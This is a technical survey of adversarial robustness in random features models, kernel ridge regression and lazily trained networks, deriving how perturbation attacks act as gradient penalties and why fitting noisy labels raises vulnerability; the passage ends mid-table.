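# Adversarial robustness in random features models, kernel ridge regression and lazily trained networks: what exact high-dimensional analysis shows

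## The models and the limits in which they can be solved

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model gives a badly wrong output. Neural networks are highly vulnerable to such changes. The usual defence is adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst perturbation of each training input. This defence is only partly effective. Hassani and Javanmard (2022) point out in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* that even networks trained this way do considerably worse on perturbed inputs than networks can do on clean ones.

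It is hard to find the cause of adversarial vulnerability by studying a deep network directly, because nobody can write down the function that its training produces. Random features models, kernel ridge regression and very wide networks whose weights barely move during training are simpler. They all reduce to least-squares problems with explicit solutions, and when the problem is large, their errors can be calculated from formulas. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) still describes theoretical understanding of robustness as scarce, even in this tractable setting.

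### Three families of models

The training set has n samples. Each input xᵢ is a vector of d numbers, and its label is yᵢ = f⋆(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where f⋆ is the unknown target function and the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance τ². Most of the exact results take inputs that are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere of radius √d, so every input has norm close to √d. Ordinary test error is the expected squared error on a fresh input. Adversarial risk is the expected squared error after an attacker moves the fresh input to the point within radius r where the error is largest.

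A two-layer network with m hidden neurons computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, max(z, 0). In the random features model, which Rahimi and Recht introduced as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, the first-layer weights wⱼ are random vectors of length one that stay frozen. Training chooses only the output weights a, by minimizing

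(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λm‖a‖².

This is ridge regression, least squares with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The model is nonlinear in the input x but linear in a, so the minimizer has a closed form. If Φ is the n × m matrix with entries σ(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩), then a = (ΦᵀΦ + nmλI)⁻¹Φᵀy.

Kernel ridge regression starts from a kernel K(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Every kernel comes with a space of functions and a norm ‖f‖ on that space, and a function that oscillates sharply generally has a large norm. The method minimizes (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖² over the whole space. That looks like an infinite-dimensional problem. A classical result, the representer theorem, cuts it down to n unknowns, because the minimizer always has the form Σᵢ cᵢK(xᵢ, x). The squared norm of such a function is cᵀK(X,X)c, where K(X,X) is the n × n matrix of similarities between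 training inputs. Substituting and solving for c gives

f(x) = K(x,X) (K(X,X) + nλI)⁻¹ y.

Setting λ to zero gives the minimum-norm interpolator, f(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ y. It fits every training label exactly, including the noise, and has the smallest norm of all functions in the space that do so. Its squared norm is yᵀK(X,X)⁻¹y. The norm is large if the kernel matrix has an eigenvalue close to zero and the labels have a component along the matching eigenvector, as noisy labels nearly always do.

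### How wide networks become kernel methods

A random features model is already a kernel method, with the kernel

Kₘ(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) σ(⟨wⱼ, x′⟩).

This is an average over m independent random neurons. As m grows with d held fixed, it converges by the law of large numbers to the expectation over a single random neuron, which doesn't depend on the sampled weights. For the ReLU and inputs on the sphere of radius √d, the limit is K(x, x′) = [√(1−u²) + u(π − arccos u)]/(2π), with u = ⟨x, x′⟩/d.

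Networks that train all their weights need one more step, which Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, set out in detail. Write θ for all the weights together and θ₀ for their starting values. To first order,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩,

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ, so if training never takes θ far from θ₀, training the network amounts to linear regression on the features ∇f(x; θ₀). This is lazy training. It is plausible in a wide network because small changes in many weights add up to a large change in the output. *Free Dynamics of Feature Learning Processes* (2022) puts the movement of the weights at the order of one over the square root of the width.

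Misiakiewicz and Montanari also give a sufficient condition for an interpolating solution near the start. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the n training outputs with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀, and let L be the rate at which that matrix changes as the weights move. The full network has an interpolating solution close to that of its linear approximation if

L ≤ 1 / (4 ‖J⁺(y − f(X; θ₀))‖ ‖J⁺‖),

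where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse. The first factor in the denominator is the distance the weights must travel to fit the labels, and the second is large when J is close to singular. In words, the features must change slowly over the distance that training has to cover. Under conditions of this kind the training loss falls exponentially fast, and the network stays close to its linear approximation at fresh inputs as well as at the training points.

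The gradient features of a two-layer network come in two groups. The derivative with respect to the output weight aⱼ is σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), which is a random feature. The derivative with respect to the first-layer weight wⱼ is aⱼσ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)x, a vector of d features per neuron. The random features model is therefore the linearized network with its first layer frozen. The inner product of the full gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler described in 2018. For very wide networks, the NTK approaches a fixed function that does not depend on the random initialization and does not change during training.

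With a fixed kernel, one can solve the course of training too. Hou and colleagues use a start at which the network's output is zero everywhere, and give the prediction after training time t under gradient flow, the small-step limit of gradient descent:

fₜ(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−tK(X,X)/n)) y.

Training for time t fits a fraction 1 − exp(−tκ/n) of the labels' component along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue κ. Ridge regression with penalty λ fits a fraction κ/(κ + nλ). Both fit more of the components with larger eigenvalues, so stopping at time t acts much like a ridge penalty of about 1/t. As t → ∞, training converges to the minimum-norm interpolator.

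Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) caution in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that the correspondence between neural networks and kernel regression holds only in the lazy regime. Networks in general learn their features and their regression function at the same time, while regression with a fixed kernel learns only the function.

### The proportional limit

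The closed forms above still contain random matrices, and it is hard to see from them alone how the error depends on width or noise. The dependence is easier to see in the proportional limit, where n, d and m all go to infinity while the ratios m/d and n/d stay fixed. This limit suits modern practice better than the classical limit, in which only n grows, because it keeps the number of parameters comparable to the number of samples.

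In this limit the error stops being random. Take ridge regression on p features with covariance matrix Σ, and collect the n feature vectors in a matrix Z. The part of the test error that comes from label noise, the variance, equals

(τ²/n) Tr(S² (ZᵀZ/n) Σ), with S = (ZᵀZ/n + λI)⁻¹.

The trace is a sum over many directions, and no single sample has much influence on it, so its fluctuations average out. The same is true of the bias, the part of the error that remains without noise. Misiakiewicz and Montanari state that when p/n and λ stay within constant bounds, the variance and bias each match a deterministic formula to within relative errors of n^(−0.99) and n^(−0.49), respectively, with probability at least 1 − n^(−10).

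The formula has a useful reading. It replaces the random matrix ZᵀZ/n by its average Σ, and pays for this by replacing λ with a larger effective penalty Λ, the solution of

n(1 − λ/Λ) = Tr(Σ(Σ + ΛI)⁻¹).

When p exceeds n, Λ is positive even if λ is zero. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call this self-induced regularization, because the randomness of the features acts like a ridge penalty. In the simplest case, where Σ = I and λ = 0, the equation gives Λ = p/n − 1 and the variance is τ²n/(p − n). The variance is infinite when p = n and shrinks towards zero as p grows. The bias is (1 − n/p) times the squared length of the true coefficient vector, and it grows with p.

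Some of the theory uses a different limit. Hou and colleagues hold d fixed, let n grow and obtain rates up to constants. They list extending their results to growing d as an open problem.

### Double descent

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, carried out the calculation for random features. Their target function is a linear part ⟨β, x⟩ plus a random nonlinear part of variance s². For any fixed positive penalty (their λ is d times the one used here), the test error, measured against f⋆ itself, converges to

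‖β‖²·B + (τ² + s²)·V + s².

B and V are explicit functions of m/d, n/d, the penalty and the activation. The formulas are long but easy to evaluate. Simulations with n = 300 and d = 100 already match the curves closely.

If the penalty then goes to zero, the error as a function of width has the shape that has become known as double descent. For narrow models it first falls and then rises. At m/n = 1, where the model first has enough parameters to fit every label, both B and V diverge. Beyond that point both fall strictly as m grows, and the lowest error lies at infinite width. (Mei and Montanari let the dimension grow first and the penalty vanish second. They conjectured, without proving it, that the minimum-norm interpolator has the same error.)

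At m = n the feature matrix Φ is square and has singular values near zero, so fitting the labels takes very large output weights. With more neurons, many sets of weights fit the labels, and the minimum-norm solution is one with small weights. The calculated value of m‖a‖² therefore rises until m = n, then falls and levels off, so past this point wider models are simpler in the sense of having a smaller norm. Unlike in plain linear regression, the bias B also diverges at m = n, so the peak occurs even without label noise. The bias then falls beyond the peak, which also doesn't happen in plain linear regression, and this makes very wide models perform best.

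Choosing the best λ at each width removes the peak, and the error then falls steadily with m. For a very wide model, the best λ is positive when the signal is weak relative to the noise and zero when it is strong, in which case a model that interpolates its training data is optimal for ordinary test error.

### Gaussian equivalence

Mei and Montanari noticed that their formula also describes a much simpler model. Split the activation into a constant, a linear part and a remainder, using a standard Gaussian variable G:

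μ₀ = E[σ(G)], μ₁ = E[Gσ(G)], μ₂² = E[σ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

Then, for the purpose of computing errors in the proportional limit, one may replace the features by

σ(Wx) → μ₀1 + μ₁Wx + μ₂u,

where W is the matrix with rows wⱼ, 1 is the all-ones vector and u is a vector of m independent standard Gaussians that have nothing to do with x. This is Gaussian equivalence. Hassani and Javanmard work with the centred ReLU, max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π), for which μ₀ = 0, μ₁ = 1/2 and μ₂ = √(1/4 − 1/(2π)), or about 0.30.

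Heuristically, noise can replace the remainder, even though the remainder is a deterministic function of x, because the remainders of different neurons are nearly uncorrelated. Two random unit vectors in high dimension are almost orthogonal, with an inner product of order 1/√d, and the correlation between two neurons' remainders is of the order of that inner product squared, about 1/d. Each remainder has the same mean and variance as the noise that replaces it, and a sum of many nearly uncorrelated terms is hard to distinguish from a sum of independent ones.

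With the replacement made, one can read off how a random features model errs. For a linear target and the centred ReLU, the expected squared error on a noisy label is

τ² + ‖μ₁Wᵀa − β‖² + μ₂²‖a‖².

The middle term measures how well the linear part of the network matches the target. The last term comes from the nonlinear remainder, which adds noise to every prediction in proportion to the squared size of the output weights. Hassani and Javanmard later proved a version of the equivalence that holds under adversarial training, and their exact formulas depend on it.

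The nonlinear part of the target acts like label noise, because its variance s² is added to the noise variance τ² in the formula for the test error. Mei and Montanari checked this with three targets, namely x₁ plus noise of variance 0.5 and two noiseless targets that each add a quadratic term of variance 0.5 to x₁. The three error curves nearly coincided. The theorem covers only random nonlinear parts, so the agreement for these two fixed quadratics is numerical evidence.

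### Why kernels in high dimension learn only low-degree polynomials

The loss of the nonlinear part is one case of a general limit. Consider a smooth kernel that depends only on u = ⟨x, x′⟩/d, and expand it in powers of u with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. On the diagonal of the kernel matrix u equals 1, and the degree-k term contributes cₖ in full. Off the diagonal u is of order 1/√d, so the same term is of order d^(−k/2). These tiny entries matter only when there are enough of them, which takes roughly d^k samples, about as many as there are distinct monomials of degree k. With n well above d^ℓ but well below d^(ℓ+1), every term of degree above ℓ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and

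K(X,X) ≈ K_low(X,X) + γI,

where K_low is the part of degree at most ℓ and γ is the sum of the remaining coefficients. In the formula for kernel ridge regression, γ simply adds to nλ. The high-degree part of the kernel cannot help the method learn high-degree functions. It acts as an extra ridge penalty.

When n is proportional to d, only degree one survives. For the infinitely wide random features model with centred ReLU, the kernel matrix is roughly XXᵀ/(4d) + 0.09·I, where 1/4 and 0.09 are the coefficients μ₁² and μ₂² from Gaussian equivalence. With λ = 0, this model fits every noisy label exactly, but at fresh inputs it predicts almost like linear ridge regression with a penalty term of 0.09 in place of nλ. The high-degree part of the kernel makes up the difference between the linear prediction and the label at each training point. It contributes negligibly at fresh inputs because they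 are nearly orthogonal to all the training inputs, so interpolation can be harmless for ordinary test error.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved the general statement for inputs uniform on the sphere. If n is below d^(ℓ+1) by any small power of d, no method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can beat the best degree-ℓ polynomial. Kernel ridge regression matches that polynomial once n is above d^ℓ by a small power of d, even with a vanishing penalty. The NTK of a fully connected network of any depth, with the usual Gaussian starting weights, is rotation-invariant, so extra layers do not help. Even a simple target like x₁³ − 3x₁ cannot be learned until n is close to d³. Width imposes a similar limit. Even with unlimited data, a random features model with width m between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) fits only degree ℓ, while the linearized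 first layer reaches degree ℓ + 1.

Networks trained outside the lazy regime do not have this limitation. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a target that is a single neuron. Gradient descent on one neuron learns it efficiently, while random features and NTK models keep a positive error at any width polynomial in d. The solvable models describe networks that cannot adapt their features to the target, so their results may not all hold for ordinary networks.

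### The puzzle about width

Widening a random features model lowers its ordinary test error if the penalty is well chosen or, without a penalty, once the width m is far enough above the number of samples n. Results on adversarial robustness seem to conflict. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, recounts a conjecture by Bubeck and colleagues that any two-layer network of width m that memorizes n noisy labels must somewhere have a slope of at least order √(n/m), up to logarithmic factors. If so, a smooth fit requires at least about as many neurons as samples, and robustness requires width. Yet Hassani and Javanmard found that extra width generally raises the adversarial risk of adversarially trained random features models, and that against a strong enough attacker the best model can have fewer parameters than samples. Earlier work on adversarially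 trained linear models pointed the same way, but it is weaker evidence about width because those models tend to do best with few parameters even without an attacker. But the conjecture concerns the steepest slope of a network that fits its noisy training labels, whereas adversarial risk is an average over test inputs and applies equally to models that never fit those labels. Hassani and Javanmard doubt that a robust model should interpolate at all, since a model with too few parameters to do so may still have a small slope everywhere.

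## How an attack becomes a penalty on the gradient

Written as a formula, the adversarial risk of a model f is

AR(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of (y − f(x + δ))² ],

where the average runs over fresh inputs x and their noisy labels y. The attacker knows the trained model, the input and the label, and may choose a different perturbation δ for every input. The label stays as it was before the attack, even if the true answer at x + δ is different. That convention turns out to matter a good deal.

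This quantity is awkward to work with because it has a maximum inside the average. For random features models, though, it is simple to approximate, because the attacker increases the absolute error by about r times the length of the model's gradient. For linear functions this is exact.

### Linear functions

Take f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩ and write e = y − ⟨θ, x⟩ for the residual, the error before the attack. Moving the input by δ changes the residual to e − ⟨θ, δ⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨θ, δ⟩ lies between −r‖θ‖ and r‖θ‖, and the attacker reaches either end by moving the input a distance r along θ or against it. The better choice is the one that enlarges the residual, so

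max |y − f(x + δ)| = |e| + r‖θ‖.

Squaring and averaging gives three terms. Let M² = E[e²] be the mean squared error on noisy labels. If the residual is Gaussian, the average of |e| is √(2/π)·M, or about 0.80M, and

AR = M² + 2√(2/π)·rM‖θ‖ + r²‖θ‖².

The term r²‖θ‖² is an ordinary ridge penalty of strength r². The cross term has no counterpart in ridge regression. It is proportional to both the error and the slope, so the same slope adds more to the loss in a model that already predicts badly. It also grows with r rather than r², so it is the larger of the two when the attack is weak.

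*Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) contains the same formula, written for half the squared error, and two consequences of it. One is that adversarial risk lies between M² + r²‖θ‖² and twice that amount, so for a linear function it equals a ridge objective up to a factor of two. The other is that exactly one linear function minimizes it. To see this, complete the square:

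AR = (M + √(2/π)·r‖θ‖)² + (1 − 2/π)·r²‖θ‖².

Both terms are convex in θ, and the last is strictly convex. The minimizer is therefore unique even when many values of θ give the same ordinary error, as happens when some input directions never vary.

### ReLU random features

A random features model is not linear in its input, so the best attack has no exact formula. Hassani and Javanmard prove that with ReLU neurons the formula for a linear model is still nearly right. At an input x, the gradient of the network is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the active neurons, those with ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ > 0. Each ReLU neuron is linear on either side of zero, so if an attack moved no neuron's input across zero, the network would be exactly linear along the way and the attacker would gain exactly r‖∇f(x)‖.

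Only a small fraction of neurons cross zero, because the attack usually shifts a neuron's input by much less than the input's size. The input to each neuron, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩, is a standard Gaussian variable, so its size is usually around one. The attack shifts it by ⟨wⱼ, δ⟩, and the sum of the squares of these shifts over all m neurons is at most r² times the squared largest singular value of W. This bound is a constant in the proportional limit, so a typical shift is at most about 1/√m.

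To turn this into a count, Hassani and Javanmard use a threshold of d^(−1/3). At most about d^(2/3) neurons can shift by more than the threshold, because each of them uses up d^(−2/3) of a fixed budget. And only about d^(2/3) log d neurons start within the threshold of zero. Every neuron that crosses belongs to one of these groups, so the number of crossings is a vanishing share of the m neurons. Provided that no single output weight is much larger than 1/√d, the crossings change the output by an amount of order d^(−1/6) log d, and

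max |y − f(x + δ)| ≈ |y − f(x)| + r‖∇f(x)‖.

The error term shrinks very slowly. At d = 1000, d^(−1/6) log d is still about 2, so the bound alone guarantees little at realistic sizes. The evidence that the approximation works at these sizes comes from simulations of adversarially trained models with d = 100 and n = 300, where the measured risks lie close to the predicted curves.

One more step removes the dependence on x. Hassani and Javanmard show that the squared gradient length is nearly the same at all but a vanishing fraction of inputs, and that this holds for all permitted output weights at once. One can then replace ‖∇f(x)‖ by its root mean square, G. With a Gaussian residual, as Gaussian equivalence provides, the adversarial risk becomes

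AR ≈ M² + 2√(2/π)·rMG + r²G².

This is the linear formula with G in place of ‖θ‖. In their notation G is ‖Ja‖, where J is the square root of an m × m matrix described below. (The published formula has aᵀJa where the last term should have ‖Ja‖². Expanding the square from which it comes gives ‖Ja‖², and parts of the appendix use J for the matrix without the root.)

### What the gradient term contains

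The matrix J² has one entry for each pair of neurons. If u = ⟨wⱼ, wₖ⟩, the entry is

u(π − arccos u)/(2π).

The factor multiplying u is the probability that both neurons are active at a random input. On the diagonal u = 1, and the entry is 1/2. Off the diagonal u is of order 1/√d, and the entry is close to u/4, with a correction of about u²/(2π). The corrections add up to roughly (Σⱼ aⱼ)²/(2πd), which is negligible when the sum of the output weights is well below √d, another condition of the proof. What remains is

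G² ≈ ½‖a‖² + ¼(‖Wᵀa‖² − ‖a‖²) = ¼‖Wᵀa‖² + ¼‖a‖².

The term ¼‖Wᵀa‖² is the squared slope of the network's linear component, ½Wᵀa. This component must equal β for the network to learn a linear target ⟨β, x⟩, so any good model has a slope of about ‖β‖.

The term ¼‖a‖² comes from neurons switching on and off. At a random input, each neuron is active with probability one half, so it contributes either aⱼwⱼ or 0 to the gradient, which we can write as ½aⱼwⱼ ± ½aⱼwⱼ. The signs are nearly independent across neurons and the vectors wⱼ are nearly orthogonal, so the fluctuating part of the gradient has squared length close to ¼Σⱼaⱼ². Its direction changes from input to input and is unrelated to a linear target.

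Applying Gaussian equivalence before differentiating loses this second contribution. The equivalence replaces the neurons' nonlinear remainder with noise that doesn't depend on x and so has no gradient in x. Differentiating the simplified model would therefore give only the slope ½Wᵀa and miss ¼‖a‖². Hassani and Javanmard avoid this mistake by computing the attack's effect on the real network first and only then replacing the features.

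An attack acts partly as a ridge penalty, because the last term of the formula includes r²‖a‖²/4, which is the penalty λm‖a‖² with λ = r²/(4m). The attack also penalizes the linear slope, and ridge regression has no matching penalty.

How large ‖a‖ must be depends on what the network has to fit. Suppose that m = 11d and the linear component equals a vector β of length one. The smallest-norm output weights that achieve this have ‖a‖² ≈ 0.4, which gives G² ≈ 1.1, compared with 1 for the target's squared slope. So a wide random features model can represent a linear function with a gradient only slightly larger than the function's own. Any large excess must come from something else in training, and the main candidate is fitting noisy labels.

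### A benchmark

Much of Hassani and Javanmard's numerical work uses the target y = ⟨β, x⟩ + ε, with standard Gaussian inputs, ‖β‖ = 1 and noise variance τ² = 0.5. Before looking at trained models, we should find the best performance any predictor could achieve on this problem.

The true function ⟨β, x⟩ has M² = 0.5 and G = 1. Its adversarial risk is therefore

0.5 + 1.13r + r².

At r = 0.1 this is about 0.62, not far above the noise variance of 0.5, and at r = 1 it is about 2.63. A model that predicts zero for every input has no gradient to exploit, so its risk is 1 + τ² = 1.5 for any r. Once r exceeds about 0.58, predicting zero has a lower risk under attack than predicting with the true function.

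One can also ask for the best linear function. It has to be a multiple cβ, since any slope orthogonal to β adds both error and gradient. Minimizing the risk over c gives these values:

| Attack radius r | Risk of the true function | Risk of predicting zero | Lowest risk of any linear function | Best c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.623 | 1.5 | 0.619 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.314 | 1.5 | 1.137 | 0.64 |
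| 1 | 2.628 | 1.5 | 1.499 | 0.03 |

The attack shrinks the best slope c, as a ridge penalty would. Ridge never shrinks a coefficient to exactly zero, but the attack does once r exceeds about 1.02. This happens because the cross term and the benefit of fitting the target both grow in proportion to c near c = 0, so the cross term can outweigh the benefit even for very small c.

Risks on this benchmark therefore need a reference point. At r = 1, an adversarially trained model with a risk above 1.5 does worse than a model that ignores its input, but the true function also does much worse than that model. Doing worse than it at r = 0.1 is a much more serious failure, because a risk near 0.62 is attainable there.

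### Attacks that change the true answer

The true function does badly because the attacker changes the correct answer while the definition keeps the old label. Moving x by δ can change ⟨β, x⟩ by as much as r, and the definition penalizes a predictor that tracks this change correctly. Papers on image recognition usually justify the fixed label by saying that a small perturbation never turns a panda into something else. In regression with a linear target, almost every perturbation changes the answer a little, and the most damaging ones change it the most.

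Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study the alternative of counting only attacks that leave the true answer alone. Their problem is binary classification, where the true label depends on a score ⟨w⋆, x⟩ and the model predicts the sign of ⟨ŵ, x⟩. An attack is consistent if it flips the model's prediction without changing the true score, which forces δ to be orthogonal to w⋆. A consistent attack of Euclidean length r exists exactly when

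r‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |⟨ŵ, x⟩|,

where ŵ⊥ is the part of the model's weight vector orthogonal to w⋆. An unrestricted attacker needs only r‖ŵ‖ ≥ |⟨ŵ, x⟩|. A model whose weights point exactly along w⋆ has ŵ⊥ = 0, and no consistent attack can touch it.

With Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, the error under consistent attacks of radius r equals the error under unrestricted attacks of the smaller radius r‖ŵ⊥‖/‖ŵ‖. Consistent attacks must hold the score fixed, which is stricter than holding the label fixed, because the score can change without crossing the boundary between classes. The consistent error is therefore a lower bound on the error under label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error is an upper bound.

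The same restriction works for squared loss. If δ must be orthogonal to β, the attacker gains r times the length of the gradient's component orthogonal to β, and that length replaces G in the risk formula. On the benchmark, the true function then has a risk of 0.5 at every r and predicting zero has a risk of 1.5, so the true function ranks better, as it should. In a random features model, a linear component that matches β drops out of the penalty. The fluctuating part remains almost entirely, because removing one direction out of d hardly shortens it. The ¼‖a‖² produced by the switching of neurons is therefore a real vulnerability under either definition, while the slope needed to fit the target is penalized only under the usual one.

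In the proportional limit, a classifier trained on finitely many samples per dimension never recovers w⋆ exactly, unless the possible weight vectors are discrete or sparse. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that even the statistically optimal estimator remains partly misaligned with w⋆, so some attacks always exist even when the attacker is restricted to consistent ones.

The apparent effect of width can depend on which error is measured. Vilucchio and colleagues analyse adversarially trained classifiers in a model that stands in for random features, with the training radius and ridge penalty tuned. They compare the total error under consistent attacks with the boundary error, which counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Over the range of widths they plot, the total error falls with width and the boundary error rises slightly. In the limit of extreme width,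 both trends reverse. The two errors can move in opposite directions because the total error is the boundary error plus the ordinary error, and when a model classifies more inputs correctly, there are more that an attack can change to incorrect. The claim that wider models are less robust is therefore not well defined unless the type of error is specified.

For the solvable models, the consistent version seems to be the better measure of what a model has failed to learn. But computing it requires knowing the true function, which is possible in a solvable model but rarely on real data. Most of the exact results for random features regression also use the fixed label, so the risk of the true function remains the fairest baseline for them.

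### Four measures of robustness

Much of the theory leaves adversarial risk aside and studies the gradient directly. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, use the average gradient norm, √E‖∇f(x)‖², and justify it as a first-order approximation of adversarial risk. For a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs they derive its square as aᵀCa, where C has entries

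⟨wⱼ, wₖ⟩ · E[σ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)σ′(⟨wₖ, x⟩)].

For the ReLU, this is exactly the matrix J², so the average gradient norm equals the G in the adversarial risk formula. Dohmatob and Bietti's formula also covers other activations.

The average gradient norm does not take the labels into account. It is zero for a constant function, so it means little without the test error. Dohmatob and Bietti divide the squared norm by that of the true function, which separates the slope a model needs from the excess.

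Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, measure robustness by sensitivity, ‖x‖·‖∇f(x)‖, at a single test input. They consider an attacker who can change the input by a fixed fraction of its length, for example by altering every pixel of an image by a given amount. To first order, a perturbation of relative size ρ changes the output by at most ρ times the sensitivity. They call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the dimension grows. Multiplying all the inputs by ten and adjusting the model to match shrinks the gradient tenfold but leaves the sensitivity unchanged. This makes papers easier to compare, because some scale inputs to length 1 and others to length √d.

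The Lipschitz constant is the function's steepest slope at any input. It is the most demanding of these measures because it assumes the worst input as well as the worst perturbation. Bombari and colleagues object that an attacker can usually choose the perturbation but not the input. In random features models, the Lipschitz constant is at most ‖a‖ times the largest singular value of W, which is about 1 + √(m/d), and G is at least ‖a‖/2. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most about 2(1 + √(m/d)) times G. This bound is constant in the proportional limit but grows for very wide models.

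| Measure | Definition | Worst case over | Value for the true function of the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial risk | E[max (y − f(x + δ))²], ‖δ‖ ≤ r | perturbations | 0.62 at r = 0.1; 2.63 at r = 1 |
| Average gradient norm | √E‖∇f(x)‖² | perturbations, to first order | 1 |
| Sensitivity | ‖x‖·‖∇f(x)‖ at a test input | perturbations, to first order | about √d |
| Lipschitz constant | largest ‖∇f(x)‖ over all x | perturbations and inputs | 1 |

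Some experiments measure stability under random perturbations rather than adversarial ones, which is a much weaker test. In high dimensions, a random direction has little overlap with the gradient. A random step of length r changes a linear function by about 0.8r‖∇f‖/√d on average, while a step of the same length along the gradient changes it by r‖∇f‖. With d = 1000, the adversarial step changes the output about 40 times more, so a model can easily pass the random test and still be vulnerable to attack.

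### The size of the attack

The function in the last column of the table looks very robust when measured by its gradient, but not robust at all when measured by its sensitivity, and even less so as the dimension grows. The results differ because the two measures correspond to attacks of different sizes.

Because inputs have length close to √d, an attack of fixed radius r moves them by a fraction r/√d of their length, which vanishes as d grows. With r = 1 the fraction is about 3% at d = 1000 and 1% at d = 10,000. This is the scale at which the exact formulas hold. Vilucchio and colleagues use the same scale, but their inputs have length near 1, so their radius shrinks like 1/√d. They note that a weaker attack would have no effect in the limit and that a stronger one could flip nearly any label. At this scale, an unrestricted or consistent attack changes some of the predictions.

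Sensitivity is defined for attacks whose size is a fixed fraction ρ of the input norm, which corresponds to r = ρ√d. Such an attack moves the output of the true linear function by ρ√d, so no constant can bound its sensitivity as d grows. Other functions with the same output variance do no better on average. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality says that for standard Gaussian inputs the variance of f(x) is at most E‖∇f(x)‖², so a function whose outputs have variance 1 must have a mean squared gradient norm of at least 1, and a linear function attains this minimum. If a model's sensitivity stays bounded, its gradient is at most of order 1/√d and the variance of its outputs is at most of order 1/d. Such a model may still fit its training labels, because the training inputs are few points in a very large space, but it is nearly constant on fresh inputs and so has not learned a target that varies.

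In this setting, then, a model that predicts a varying target well can't have bounded sensitivity, so large sensitivity doesn't by itself show that a model is worse than it needs to be. It is more useful to compare the sensitivity with √d times the target's standard deviation, just as it is useful to compare adversarial risk with the risk of the true function.

The linear approximation is also less reliable at the larger scale. With r = ρ√d, the shifts ⟨wⱼ, δ⟩ can be of order ρ for a typical neuron, and a small but fixed share of the neurons changes sign. The gradient at x therefore gives only a rough estimate of the attack's effect, however large d is.

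How much of this carries over to real data depends on how the inputs vary. Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction are the hardest case, because they vary little along any one direction, so a function needs a large gradient to vary much between inputs. If a few directions carry most of the variance, as is common in images, a function of those directions can vary a lot between inputs and still have a small gradient. Vilucchio and colleagues find this effect in a classification problem where the variances follow a power law and the true weights lie along the direction of largest variance. A steeper power law makes consistent attacks less likely for every predictor they consider. Calculations with equal variances may therefore overstate how fragile a good predictor of real images has to be.

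## Why fitting noisy labels raises the gradient

Suppose that n inputs of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, and that their labels are pure noise with variance 1. The best predictor for fresh data answers zero everywhere. The minimum-norm linear interpolator is instead ⟨θ, x⟩ with

θ = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

By Pythagoras, ‖θ‖² = Σᵢ yᵢ², which is close to n, so the gradient has length about √n. Fitting each label requires a slope of only about 1 in its own direction, but an attacker can combine all n slopes by moving along the gradient. With n = 100, the gradient has length 10, so a step of length 0.1 along it changes the output by 1, which is the size of a typical label.

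The large gradient barely affects ordinary test error. Random inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so the example describes 100 random inputs in dimension 10,000 almost exactly. The interpolator's prediction at a fresh input has variance n/d = 0.01, which raises the test error from 1 to 1.01. Under an attack of radius 0.1, however, the formula for linear functions gives an adversarial risk of about 3.6 if the noise is Gaussian, compared with 1 for the zero function.

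If the inputs have length √d instead, the gradient is √d times smaller, or 0.1, and the same attack has radius 10, but the sensitivity is still √n. Most papers on memorization use inputs of length 1, as do the bounds below unless otherwise stated.

With a ridge penalty, the model fits only part of the noise. The kernel matrix of orthogonal unit inputs is the identity, so ridge regression multiplies θ by 1/(1 + nλ). The length of the gradient falls to √n/(1 + nλ), and the training error rises from zero to (nλ/(1 + nλ))². For n = 100 and nλ = 1, the gradient has length 5 and the training error is 0.25.

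### Dohmatob's tradeoff

Dohmatob proved in 2021 that this exchange between training error and gradient is a general feature of the solvable models. Write G for the average gradient norm of a fitted function. Then, with high probability over the training set and up to logarithmic factors,

G ≥ c · (τ² − training error) · √n,

where τ² is the noise variance, which is also the lowest test error any predictor can reach, and c does not depend on n. The bound applies to every function of the form Σᵢ cᵢK(xᵢ, x). That covers the minimum-norm interpolator, ridge regression with any penalty, and gradient flow from a zero start stopped at any time.

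The theorem assumes inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere and a noise variance that stays above a fixed positive constant. The labels may contain a linear signal ⟨β, x⟩ with ‖β‖ ≤ 1. The growth rate of the bound depends on the model:

| Model | Regime | Lower bound when the model memorizes | Does the minimum-norm interpolator attain it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | n/d below a constant less than 1 | √n | Yes |
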